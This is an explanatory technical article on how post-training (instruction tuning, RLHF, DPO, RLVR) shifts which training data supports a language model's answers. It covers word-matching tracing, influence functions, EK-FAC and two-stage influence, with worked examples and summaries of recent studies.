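# How post-training changes which training data supports a language model's behaviour

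## What is post-training, and what does it mean for training data to support an answer?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, the network learns to do this from trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and stops when it has finished. It uses a tiny fraction of the data but changes most of what a user sees. It is therefore not obvious whether a chat model's answer rests on the pretraining data or on the much smaller post-training set.

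Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares how a model responds to the same prompt before and after post-training. The prompt is an unfinished sentence that asks, in effect, who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, Meta's base model, begins with George W. Bush, moves on to the governor of Florida and to John McCain, and then covers internet gambling rules, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) built from that base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

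Both outputs contain the right name, so post-training did not have to supply it. Post-training changed the text around the name. Other prompts show the difference more clearly. Lambert notes that a base model asked for the capital of France might continue with a question about the capital of Germany, because a list of questions is a plausible continuation. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) lists the usual failures: base models repeat the question, invent more questions, add background, or answer in a muddled way.

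### The training stages and their objectives

Many developers now add a phase called mid-training between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) defines it as any intermediate phase that mixes general pretraining text with more specialised data, such as code, mathematics or examples in instruction format. It is typically shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training, and the model is still trained to predict the next token.

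Post-training proper usually opens with instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning or SFT. Developers collect prompts, pair each with the response that the model should give, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ the response tokens before that position. $D$ is the set of example pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it, and $p_\theta$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns. The sum covers only response tokens because developers mask the prompt out of the loss. The model still reads the prompt, but it isn't trained to predict what users write. Apart from the mask, this is the pretraining loss, so the formula doesn't prevent instruction tuning from teaching new facts. But instruction tuning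 changes the weights in smaller steps. According to Lambert, OLMo 2, a family of open models from AI2, had a peak learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of $3\times10^{-4}$ in pretraining and $1\times10^{-5}$ in instruction tuning, thirty times smaller.

Next comes preference optimisation, which works from comparisons instead of model answers. In its original form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model $r$ to their choices by minimising $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$. The symbol $y_c$ stands for the chosen response, $y_r$ for the rejected one, and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The language model then generates responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the weights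 to reach

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for drifting from $p_{\text{ref}}$, the model at the start of this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ over the responses that the current model produces, and it is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the standard recipe $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the instruction-tuned model, so the penalty keeps the result close to that model and only indirectly to the pretrained one.

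The objective has an exact solution, and it matters for everything that follows. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write it as

$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal outcome is the starting distribution, reweighted by reward. A response to which the starting model gave no probability still gets none. A rare response can overtake a common one, but it has to pay for its rarity: if it starts out a thousand times less likely, its reward must be higher by more than $\beta\ln 1000$, or about $6.9\beta$. A small $\beta$ makes such reversals cheap.

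Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets to the same place without a separate reward model. Solve the last equation for the reward, and $r(x,y)$ comes out as $\beta\log\big(p^*(y\mid x)/p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term in $Z(x)$. Put that into the reward model's loss, and the $Z(x)$ terms cancel, because both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

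$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

The loss falls as the gap between the two ratios widens. It can fall even if the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls more.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the response, for example by comparing the answer to a math problem with the known solution.

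Recipes differ in how they order these steps. Tülu 3 uses instruction tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. The release accompanying *Tulu 3* (2024) includes a copy of the model after each step, so anyone can compare consecutive stages. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, went through large-scale RLVR, then another round of instruction tuning on about 800,000 samples, then more reinforcement learning.

### How the data divides between the stages

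Few developers publish their training data, so exact proportions are known for only a few models. One is OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter chat model from AI2. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built a search engine over all the model's training data and counted the contents. The shares in the last column are calculated from their counts.

| Stage | Documents | Tokens | Share of tokens |
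|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion | 99.2% |
| Mid-training | 81 million | 34 billion | 0.7% |
| Post-training (SFT, DPO and RLVR) | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion | 0.035% |

For every token of post-training data there are nearly 2,900 from pretraining. (The mid-training row leaves out sources that pretraining had already used.)

Post-training may influence the model more than its share of the data in this table suggests, because it comes last and concentrates on the format in which users will later meet the model. In reinforcement learning, the model also trains on responses it generates during training, which counts of a fixed dataset leave out. The gap between pretraining and post-training is smaller when measured in time or computing power. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56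 days from start to evaluation. Post-training took roughly nine of those days, including repeated trial runs. For DeepSeek R1, Lambert puts reinforcement learning at 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining, and he expects post-training's share to keep rising.

### Three meanings of support

Suppose a chat model states when the Space Needle was built, and a page in its training data contains the same clause. Whether the page supports the statement depends on which of three relations we mean by "support", and people easily confuse them.

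The strictest sense is dependence, which means that the output would have been different without the data. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call this contributive attribution and illustrate it with a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If the model were retrained without some source and answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source contributed to the original claim. If it gave the same distance in metres, the source did not contribute, because the claim is the same. They distinguish this from a change in loss, which reflects how probable the original answer is. A source can shift that probability slightly without changing the answer. Dependence best fits the plain word "support" because it is the only sense that concerns what produced the output.

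Proving that an answer depends on particular training data requires a second model, trained without that data but otherwise identical. This is rarely affordable at full scale, so researchers often estimate the effect instead, for example with influence functions, which use gradients to approximate how changing one example's weight would affect the model. Retraining is feasible for a small model. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a model with one billion parameters. They used the official data in the official order, except that they replaced some of the text with one document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, chosen by coin flip. The other document in each pair was left out. They compared the result with AI2's own run, which did not include the inserted documents.

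On the 4,832 pairs in which both documents were new to the model and the inserted one appeared once, insertion raised that document's log-probability relative to its partner's by 0.0221 per token, making each token about 2% more probable on average. Banaei and colleagues then gave both models the same SFT, DPO and RLVR, and 89% of the difference remained. The small effect of the mid-training data therefore largely survived post-training, at least in one small model. However, they scored raw document text without the markers that open a user's turn in a chat, so the result shows what the weights retain but provides little evidence about whether an answer to a user would draw on it.

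The same experiment shows why it is hard to measure dependence on a single document. Research papers that nobody inserted also became more probable, by 0.0421 per token, which is more than the 0.0232 that an inserted paper gained over its partner. Banaei and colleagues attribute this to spillover from the other papers in the batch. Training on a document can thus make similar documents more probable too. Removing any one page that mentions the capital of France would presumably not change a model's answer about it, but removing every such page might change it a great deal. Dependence therefore has to be stated for a set of data, and the result can depend on which set is chosen.

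Repetition of wording is a much weaker relation and much easier to establish. It takes the complete training data and a text search, which OLMoTrace performs in about 4.5 seconds per response. But a match depends on the two texts, not on which model produced the output. As Worledge and colleagues point out, if a different model had produced the same sentence, the same sources would corroborate it, even if that model had never trained on them. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that users should not take the documents OLMoTrace retrieves as causes of the output or as evidence for it.

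In a third relation, data teaches a trait, such as a tone or a habit of checking one's work, that later shows up in outputs on unrelated subjects, so there is no matching wording to find in the data. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports that training on 363 long tasks requiring several tools improved Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model, on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, although the training set contained no software engineering. The paper attributes the gain to better habits of setting goals and verifying results, but acknowledges that the causal link still needs controlled comparisons. Those would have to vary the trait while holding topic, length and format steady, then test on tasks that share no content with any version of the data. Comparing the model before and after training cannot show that the trait caused the gain, because almost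 any extra practice might have helped.

### Two kinds of grounding

Support concerns where an output came from, while grounding is about whether the output agrees with its source. A chat model has two such sources, the knowledge it took from training and the text in its prompt, such as a contract, a search result or a patient's notes.

The two kinds of grounding can support different answers. Suppose a model learned in pretraining that Lake Constance covers 536 square kilometres, and a user pastes in a leaflet that gives the area as 600. An answer of 600 would be grounded in the supplied text, and 536 in learned content. Neither kind of grounding guarantees truth, since both the web and the leaflet may be wrong.

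Post-training could also improve a model's grounding in supplied text while weakening its grounding in learned content. For example, the base model might complete a sentence about the lake with 536 but, when given the leaflet and a question, produce more leaflet text instead of an answer. After post-training, it might answer with the leaflet's figure of 600 and stop, but give a wrong figure when asked without the leaflet.

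That case is hypothetical, but there is evidence for each half of it. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) tested models on the areas of 100 places, counting an answer as right if it fell within 5% of the true figure. The base version of gemma-3-27b, an open model from Google, got 88% right by completing sentences. The instruction-tuned version got 58% on the same kind of prompt, so the chat format cannot explain the gap. For gemma-2-27b, one generation older, accuracy fell only from 72% to 64%, which suggests that the larger drop came from the particular tuning run rather than from instruction tuning in general. Khalil and Mourad conclude that the newer model forgot facts. But they drew only 8 to 12 samples per question wording, so the model may still store some of the missing answers and produce them too rarely to appear in so few samples.

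By contrast, *From Search to Decision* (2026), a review of how post-training affects the way models search for and use information, finds growing evidence that models get better at judging whether a passage supports a claim, judging whether the evidence is sufficient, and answering from that evidence. The two works study different models and tasks, so together they make the trade-off plausible but don't show it in any one model.

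### Selects, adds or overrides

Three competing accounts of post-training could explain results like these. In the first, which Lambert calls the elicitation view, post-training selects behaviour the base model could already produce and makes it reliable. A stronger version, the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly selects a format. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) provides evidence for this view. It trained Llama-2-7B on responses alone, with the instructions deleted. The resulting model won 43.3% of comparisons against a conventionally tuned one, while the base model won 2.4%. The training examples didn't show how a response relates to an instruction, so the model presumably learned that in pretraining.

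On the second account, post-training adds content or skill that the base model lacked. The mathematics doesn't rule this out. Li and Liu observe that the reweighting account fails when example responses are ones the base model would practically never generate. Lambert himself thinks that as developers use more computing power on the later stages of training, the elicitation view will eventually be true only of light post-training.

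Finally, post-training may override a pattern learned in pretraining. The pattern remains in the weights, but the model now does something that conflicts with it, such as refusing to give an answer that its base version would have given.

We can distinguish the three cases by asking what would happen if we removed the post-training examples behind an answer and trained the model again. If post-training had selected the answer's content, the same content should return, but less reliably and in a worse format. If it had added the content, the content should disappear. If it had overridden a different answer that pretraining supports, that answer should return. One response can mix all three, so the test works better on parts of an answer than on the whole. Post-training appears to have selected the name in the reply about the 2006 president, and it suppressed the base model's drift into gambling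 law.

The hardest distinction to make is between selecting a behaviour the base model already had and adding a new one. A language model gives nearly every string of tokens some probability above zero, so in the strict sense the base model could already have produced nearly any answer. Li and Liu therefore replace the strict sense with "accessible support", meaning the behaviours that a model can practically produce within a limited budget of sampling and search. (This is a different use of "support" from training data supporting an answer.) Under their definition, a correct proof that turns up once in ten thousand attempts counts as already there only if the budget allows ten thousand attempts. Two teams with the same data and different budgets could therefore reach opposite conclusions, each correct for its own budget.

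What a base model has already learned depends on its training recipe. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and worked reasoning in Olmo 3's mid-training to prepare the model for post-training. Comparing such a model before and after post-training therefore credits the base model with some of what an older recipe would have taught later. Mid-training data can also have a large effect on the results of fine-tuning. Liu, Neubig and Xiong fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on the same Python code after two different kinds of mid-training. The loss was 1.888 when mid-training had included code and 2.174 when it had continued with ordinary web text.

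## Which documents do tracing methods find behind a post-trained model's answers?

Retraining takes too much compute at full scale, so researchers trace a large model's answers by searching the training data for their wording or by using gradients to estimate how much each document influenced them.

### Matching the answer's words

OLMoTrace finds word-for-word matches with a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the training data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. For each token of a response, it looks up where the rest of the response would fall in that order and finds the longest stretch starting at that token that also occurs in the training data. It then discards stretches that lie inside longer ones. Many of the remaining matches are stock phrases, so OLMoTrace multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches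 with the lowest products, about one for every twenty tokens of the response. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how much vocabulary they share with the prompt and the response.

A matching page is not necessarily a cause of the answer, because the model may have learned the same fact from hundreds of pages that word it differently.

Word matching also cannot show whether post-training has changed which pretraining pages an answer depends on. If a base model and its chat version write the same sentence, a search of the pretraining data returns the same pages for both, even if the sentence depends on different pages in each model. If they word their answers differently, the search returns different pages, but only because the wording differs.

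### The influence of one document

Influence functions estimate dependence itself. They come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang introduced them to deep learning in 2017. Start with a model whose weights $\theta^*$ minimise the average loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell(z_i,\theta)$ over $N$ training examples. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that the best weights become

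$$\theta^*(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\ell(z,\theta).$$

Setting $\varepsilon=-1/N$ would remove the example altogether. For any value of $\varepsilon$, the gradient (the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each weight) is zero at the minimum:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}\big(\theta^*(\varepsilon)\big)+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell\big(z,\theta^*(\varepsilon)\big)=0.$$

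Differentiating this equation with respect to $\varepsilon$, and then setting $\varepsilon$ to zero, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. Counting $z$ more heavily pushes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on $z$. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ makes this movement large in directions that barely raise the loss on the rest of the data and small in directions that raise it sharply.

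It remains to get from the weights to an answer. Let $f(\theta)$ be the log-probability that the model assigns to the answer. By the chain rule, the document's influence on it is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top\frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon}=-\,\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*).$$

A positive score means that giving the document more weight would make the answer more probable. Multiplying the score by $-1/N$ predicts the effect of removing the document. This prediction extrapolates linearly from the current weights, so it is most reliable for small changes. The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum, but developers usually stop training a language model before that point.

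### What EK-FAC approximates

For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, which makes it far too large to store, let alone invert. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues made influence functions usable at this scale with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps.

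First they replace $H$ with a related matrix, the Gauss–Newton matrix, and add a small constant to its diagonal. The constant, called damping, guarantees that the matrix has an inverse. Then they ignore interactions between layers, which leaves one block $G$ per layer. Within a layer, the gradient is a product of two vectors: the layer's input $a$ and the gradient $g$ at its output. EK-FAC treats these two as independent, so that

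$$G=\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\otimes gg^\top\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb{E}\big[gg^\top\big]=A\otimes S.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix by multiplying each entry of one small matrix by the whole of another. The inverse of $A\otimes S$ is $A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$, so only $A$ and $S$ need to be inverted. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $A$ and $S$ have 4,096 rows each, while the full block has nearly 17 million. The eigenvalue correction partly corrects the error introduced by the independence assumption. It keeps the directions given by $A$ and $S$, but measures the average squared gradient along each direction instead of inferring it from the two factors.

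To measure how much accuracy this loses, Bao and colleagues trained a model with about 1.6 million parameters and ranked 500 candidate documents for each of ten test passages. They compared each method's ranking with that of conjugate gradient, a slow procedure that solves for $H^{-1}$ times a vector step by step. The rank correlation was 0.61 for EK-FAC and 0.22 for a plain dot product of gradients, which leaves out $H$. EK-FAC took about 70 minutes to prepare and then 3.6 seconds to score 500 documents, while conjugate gradient took 15 minutes to score them. With a correlation of 0.61, EK-FAC and conjugate gradient can still often rank different documents first. The comparison also doesn't test whether the influence formula predicts what retraining would do, because conjugate gradient computes the same formula.

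### Adding a second stage of training

The formula so far covers a single training run. A chat model has been through at least two, and the question is how a pretraining document affects the weights that fine-tuning leaves behind. Chen and colleagues proposed a two-stage influence function in 2020 for classifiers built on a frozen language model, and Bao and colleagues extended it to models in which fine-tuning changes all the weights. They treat fine-tuning as if it minimised its own loss plus a penalty for leaving the pretrained weights $\theta_{\text{pt}}$:

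$$\theta_{\text{ft}}=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_{\text{pt}}\|^2.$$

Developers don't normally include this penalty when they fine-tune. It stands in for the fact that fine-tuning starts at the pretrained weights and moves away from them in small steps. At the minimum, $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}}(\theta_{\text{ft}})+\lambda(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{pt}})=0$. If extra weight on a pretraining document shifts $\theta_{\text{pt}}$, the fine-tuned weights have to follow, and differentiating again shows by how much:

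$$\frac{d\theta_{\text{ft}}}{d\varepsilon}=\lambda\,(H_{\text{ft}}+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\frac{d\theta_{\text{pt}}}{d\varepsilon}.$$

Inserting the one-stage result for $d\theta_{\text{pt}}/d\varepsilon$ gives the two-stage influence of a pretraining document:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=-\,\lambda\,\nabla f(\theta_{\text{ft}})^\top\,(H_{\text{ft}}+\lambda I)^{-1}\,H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_{\text{pt}}(z,\theta_{\text{pt}}).$$

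Bao and colleagues leave out the leading $\lambda$. It is the same for every pretraining document, so leaving it out doesn't change their ranking, but it is needed to compare pretraining documents with fine-tuning examples.

That comparison is easiest to follow in a model with one parameter. Let the parameter be an estimate of the area of Lake Constance. Pretraining sets it to the average of $N=1{,}000$ figures, which comes to 536 square kilometres. Fine-tuning uses $n=10$ figures $x_j$ with an average of 600, and minimises

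$$\tfrac12\sum_{j=1}^{10}(\theta-x_j)^2+\tfrac{90}{2}\,(\theta-536)^2.$$

The solution is $(10\times600+90\times536)/100=542.4$. If one of the ten fine-tuning figures were 100 higher, the estimate would rise by 1, an influence of 0.01 per unit. If one of the thousand pretraining figures were 100 higher, the pretraining average would rise by 0.1 and the estimate by 0.09, an influence of 0.0009 per unit. A single fine-tuning figure has about eleven times the influence of a single pretraining figure. But pretraining as a whole has 90% of the weight, so raising all the pretraining figures by 100 would raise the estimate by 90, compared with 10 for the same change to all the fine-tuning figures.

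Which stage matters more depends on whether one counts per example or in total. In this model, the figure for a fine-tuning example is larger than the figure for a pretraining example whenever $\lambda$ is below 1,000, and the pretraining total is larger than the fine-tuning total whenever $\lambda$ is above 10. Both are true when $\lambda$ is between 10 and 1,000. This range is wide because the two datasets differ so much in size, and the difference is larger in real models.

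Adding up influence scores doesn't give the totals either. In this example, the two-stage formula predicts that doubling the weight of a pretraining figure moves the estimate by 0.0009 times the difference between the figure and 536, the pretraining average. Over the whole pretraining set, the positive and negative differences cancel, so the scores add up to zero, which would suggest that pretraining contributed nothing.

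In one of several tests of the two-stage formula, Bao and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning had moved the weights in two pairs of models. The distance was at most 8% of the length of the pretrained weight vector, so the penalty describes those runs reasonably well, although a small change in weights can still produce a large change in behaviour.

They then ran a fact-tracing test on BLOOMZ-560m, the fine-tuned version of the small open model BLOOM. Each question concerned one fact, such as where a person was born, and the task was to find the sentences stating that fact in a collection drawn from encyclopedia abstracts. The two-stage formula ranked these sentences higher than every alternative did, including a one-stage formula that used only the fine-tuned model, a search by shared words, and a plain product of gradients. Its lead was clear with damping values of $10^{-6}$ or less,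 but at $10^{-4}$ the gradient methods performed about equally well. Even the best method's retrieval was far from perfect.

The failures are hard to interpret because the benchmark tests whether influence finds corroborating text, counting a sentence as correct if it states the fact. A model could depend on pages that don't state the fact, and a method that correctly ranked those pages first would lose points.

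The document with the highest measured influence on an answer can contradict it. When asked where fortune cookies originated, dolly-v2-3b, an instruction-tuned model with about three billion parameters, answered China. The Wikipedia article with the highest two-stage influence says that fortune cookies are not a tradition in China and that people in Kyoto made a very similar cookie in the nineteenth century. One possible explanation is that the article, which mentions Chinese restaurants, strengthened the association between fortune cookies and China without the model learning what the article claims about that association. But the researchers had narrowed the candidates to articles similar in meaning to the question before calculating influence, so an article on fortune cookies was likely to rank first anyway.

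### Facts trace to pages, calculations to methods

Later work of this kind builds on a study by Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Ranking all the pretraining data for a single question would take about as much computing as pretraining itself, so they sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens, from across pretraining. They limited each model to 80 questions because they had to hold every question's gradient in memory during one pass over the sample.

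Forty of the questions asked for facts, such as the name and height of the world's tallest mountain. The researchers chose them so that the model got half right and half wrong. The other forty needed short calculations: two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope between two points for both. They used only calculation types that the model got right at least 80% of the time.

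The researchers checked whether each answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01% of the pretraining sample. It did for 55% of factual questions with the 7B model and 30% with the 35B model. Answers to calculations almost never appeared there, even when they occurred elsewhere in the sample. The figures for factual questions may well be too low, since the sample covers only part of the pretraining data and could have missed the most influential document.

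The rankings also differed between facts and calculations. Each factual question had a mostly distinct set of influential documents. For calculations, a document that raised the probability of one worked solution tended to raise that of others of the same type, in three of the four combinations of model and task. The effect was strongest for slope calculations, where pages giving the method in code or mathematical notation repeatedly appeared among the top 100 documents. Single documents also had less influence on calculations. When Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the answer's information content to make long and short answers comparable, the results were usually much lower for calculations than for facts.

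These findings help to interpret the word matches described earlier. A page that contains a fact is a plausible clue to where a model learned it, though the 35B model's result suggests that the model will often have learned it elsewhere. For a worked calculation, the pages that contributed most will usually contain neither the answer nor the intermediate results.

The researchers also checked whether removing influential documents has the predicted effect, but only for fine-tuning, where retraining is practical. They removed documents from a 7B model's fine-tuning data in order of influence and retrained the model. Its accuracy on reasoning and reading comprehension fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random or by gradient similarity. This supports the method, but no one has repeated the check on the pretraining documents behind the main results.

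### Averaging over kinds of document

In another experiment, removing high-scoring documents was less effective. Coalson and colleagues trained a model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, ranked the documents by their influence on toxic output, and retrained without the top 10%. Toxicity fell by no more than 10%. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, attribute the failure to scores that reflected shared function words and unusual tokens in harmless text as well as toxic passages. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tests attribution methods on invented facts, which the model can learn only from the documents that state them, and finds that the methods perform worse when there are redundant and distracting documents. It also notes that retraining is a noisy standard for judging attribution,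 since two runs on the same data can differ by chance.

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) respond to this noise by averaging scores over categories of documents. They studied the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. An automatic classifier sorted its pretraining documents into 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 combinations. The researchers drew up to 10,000 documents from each combination, for a total of 5.68 million documents and about 10.5 billion tokens.

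To score a document, they compressed its gradient with a random projection, rescaled it to unit length, and adjusted it for curvature. They then multiplied the result with the average gradient for a benchmark's correct answers, whether or not the model chose those answers. Ruis and colleagues instead traced what the model wrote.

The four benchmarks were SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations; ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions; and the social science and STEM parts of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Each benchmark produced a profile of 576 averages. SocialIQA's profile correlated only weakly with the other three (0.06 to 0.22), which correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86 (a figure caption in the paper gives the lower end as 0.53). The social science exam thus drew on much the same kinds of document as the STEM exam, chiefly technical documentation,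 and on very different kinds from the questions about social situations.

The highest-scoring category for SocialIQA was the combination of literature and customer support, which consists largely of short questions and answers from book clubs. Its average score was 16 standard deviations above the mean across categories for SocialIQA, but below the mean for the other three benchmarks. The corpus contains only about 34,000 such documents, with some 10 million tokens, compared with 305 billion tokens of academic writing on science and technology. Because the researchers sampled rare and common categories equally, the scores reflect how much a typical document of each kind matters, and a category can rank first while contributing little in total. Similarly, a fine-tuning figure in the lake example exceeds a pretraining figure although fine-tuning carries only a tenth of the weight.

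To test whether the high-scoring documents matter, the researchers used unlearning, which is further training that raises a model's loss on chosen documents while trying to preserve its other abilities. According to HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the study's public data page, they compared the 200 documents with the highest influence on each topic against 1,000 random documents on the same topic. With 24 topics and three runs of each, there were 72 comparisons per benchmark. The table gives Matlin and colleagues' figures for how many more percentage points of accuracy the model lost when it unlearned the influential documents than when it unlearned the random ones.

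| Benchmark | Correlation with SocialIQA's profile | Median extra loss of accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | – | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.09 | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.06 | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.22 | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

On SocialIQA, unlearning the influential documents did more damage than unlearning five times as many random ones, which is good evidence that the scores identified something the model uses. The evidence is weak or absent for the two MMLU benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning the random documents did slightly more harm. This may be partly because the random sets were larger and unlearning more text could do more general damage, but the result still gives no reason to trust the ARC-Challenge ranking.

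The mismatch was sharper in a further experiment, in which the researchers made the model unlearn documents about social life and tested it on questions about hints, embarrassing remarks and similar situations. After subtracting the effect of a control, accuracy on the main measure fell by 12 percentage points. Influence scores had ranked this topic only in the middle, and across all 24 topics they did not predict which one would do the most damage when unlearned. In the paper's revised version, targeted unlearning also worked selectively on two other models trained on open data, but the pattern of influential categories differed from one corpus to another.

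Unlearning is an imperfect substitute for removing documents before training, as Matlin and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on steering pretraining. Suppressed behaviour can return after training on unrelated facts, and unlearning can damage knowledge close to the target. Another limitation here is that the researchers applied it to the base model, so even the SocialIQA result shows only that the base model relies on the influential documents, not whether the chat model does.

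### The step that both studies leave out

Ruis et al. and Matlin et al. calculate the gradient for each question on the instruction-tuned model, because it follows the prompts more reliably than the base model. They calculate the document gradients and the curvature of the pretraining loss on the base model. To connect the two models, they assume that any change in the pretrained weights carries over unchanged to the fine-tuned weights. In the two-stage formula, this means replacing $\lambda(H_{\text{ft}}+\lambda I)^{-1}$ with the identity matrix.

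Post-training still has some effect on the ranking, since it determines the weights at which the researchers take the question's gradient and, for Ruis and colleagues, the wording of the answer. But neither study includes post-training examples among the documents it ranks. However much an answer owes to instruction tuning, these rankings will attribute it to pretraining pages. (Other work traces behaviour within the post-training data, such as Goodfire's *probe based data attribution*, which edits preference data and runs DPO again.)

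In the lake example, the assumption would not change the order, because it replaces the factor of 0.9 with 1 for every pretraining figure. With more parameters, the order can change. Suppose that an answer depends on two independent directions in the space of weights, and that $\lambda$ is 10. The fine-tuning loss has a curvature of 90 along the first direction and 0 along the second. The fraction of a pretraining change that survives fine-tuning is $\lambda/(h+\lambda)$, where $h$ is the curvature, so it is 0.1 in the first direction and 1 in the second. Document A adds 5 units to the answer's log-probability through the first direction, and document B adds 2 through the second. If fine-tuning preserved every change in full, A would rank first with 5 against 2, but B ranks first with 2 against 0.5 once the formula includes the fine-tuning curvature.

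Curvature is high where the fine-tuning examples strongly constrain the model's behaviour. The assumption should therefore be safest for content that post-training hardly touches, such as the height of Mount Everest. It is riskiest for tone, refusals and anything else that instruction examples cover heavily, where post-training would be most likely to override pretraining. The factual results of Ruis and colleagues are thus better supported than those of a similar study of refusals would be. Bao and colleagues' test gives some evidence that including the fine-tuning curvature improves rankings, but their one-stage baseline used the fine-tuned model throughout, so the test doesn't assess the shortcut directly.

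No published study appears to have ranked the same pretraining documents for the same questions before and after post-training, which would be the obvious way to find out what post-training changes. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) uses a similar method. It calculates attribution scores on GPT-2, an early language model, before and after fine-tuning, and tests how well each set predicts the behaviour of fine-tuned models trained on different subsets of the data. The correlation was 0.18 for scores from the pretrained model and 0.16 for scores from the fine-tuned one, so fine-tuning the model first brought no advantage. But the scores are for the fine-tuning examples, so they don't show whether an answer still depends on the same pretraining pages. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) retrieves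 documents from both pretraining and post-training data for successive versions of OLMo 2 after SFT, DPO and RLVR. However, the models it lists have all been through instruction tuning, so it has no base model for comparison.

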